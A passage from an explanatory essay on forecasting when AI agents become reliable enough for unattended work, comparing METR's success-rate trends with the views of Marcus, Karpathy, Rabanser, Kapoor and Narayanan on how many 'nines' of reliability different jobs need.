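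Even if the estimate is right, faster research does not require agents that work without review. A researcher who has agents run ten experiments, discards the four that failed and keeps the rest can move much faster than one working alone. The forecast depends on reliability later, when there is too much work for people to check and agents have to judge one another's results. The success rate needed then depends on how much harm a missed error would do. A wrong conclusion about whether a new model is safe could do far more harm than a failed experiment, which wastes some computing time.

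### Forecasts that require more nines

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, doubts that they can ever be the basis of reliable agents. At the start of 2025, he predicted that agents would remain "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases" that year. In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus (2025) argues that language models imitate how people describe tasks, such as deleting a database, without understanding what it means to do them, and that every additional step is another chance for an error. He cites a test by the company Penrose in which models kept a year of business accounts and their errors compounded over time.

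Marcus wants agents that people can trust with their calendars and bank accounts, so his standard is far above 80%. It is higher still when someone is trying to make the agent fail. In a security study he cites, even the best-protected system failed to stop 1.45% of attacks. He considers a failure rate of 0.001% unacceptable for an important public system, since an attacker can keep trying.

Marcus's prediction for 2025 is consistent with 80% horizons of about half an hour at the end of that year. His broader argument is harder to assess because it has no date. He expects useful agents to arrive eventually, but through systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and models of the world. The steady rise in success on long tasks counts against the idea that errors must accumulate until a language model fails, but it does not show that language models will reach the level of reliability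 he asks for. His point about attackers holds regardless of an agent's average success rate.

Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led the AI team at Tesla, expects slow progress because of his experience with self-driving cars. He says a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first "nine", and each further nine takes about the same amount of work. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan make the same assumption. METR's curve implies something similar, since each further nine requires multiplying the odds of success by about ten. With a 4.2-month doubling time, that takes 14 to 24 months per nine, depending on how steep the curve is. Fast and slow forecasters thus disagree partly about how many nines a job needs. Two people could accept the same trend and still give dates several years apart if one is satisfied with 80% and the other needs 99.9%.

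In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues doubt that language-model agents are on track to become reliable enough for high-stakes work. They suggest that unreliability may be one reason agents have had only gradual economic effects despite their benchmark scores. Unreliability should limit unattended use more than supervised use, because a programmer who reads every suggestion from a coding assistant can tolerate frequent errors, while a company that lets an agent answer customers or manage a database cannot. Rabanser and colleagues advise companies to set minimum reliability levels before moving an agent from testing into unattended use.

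Kapoor and Narayanan see unreliability as only one cause of slow adoption. In their account, a capable model first has to become a dependable product, and then the organisations that buy it have to change how they work. Professional rules might still require a law firm to review an agent's documents, even if the agent made fewer mistakes than the firm's staff. For such a firm, when agents can work without review depends as much on regulators and insurers as on the agents' success rate.

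It remains an open question whether general methods, such as more reinforcement learning or more computing time per task, will improve every part of reliability at once. If they do, the estimate of 14 to 24 months for each additional nine is a reasonable starting point. If consistency, discrimination and tolerance of reworded instructions each need separate work, a forecast based only on success rates will be too early for any job that depends on those qualities.
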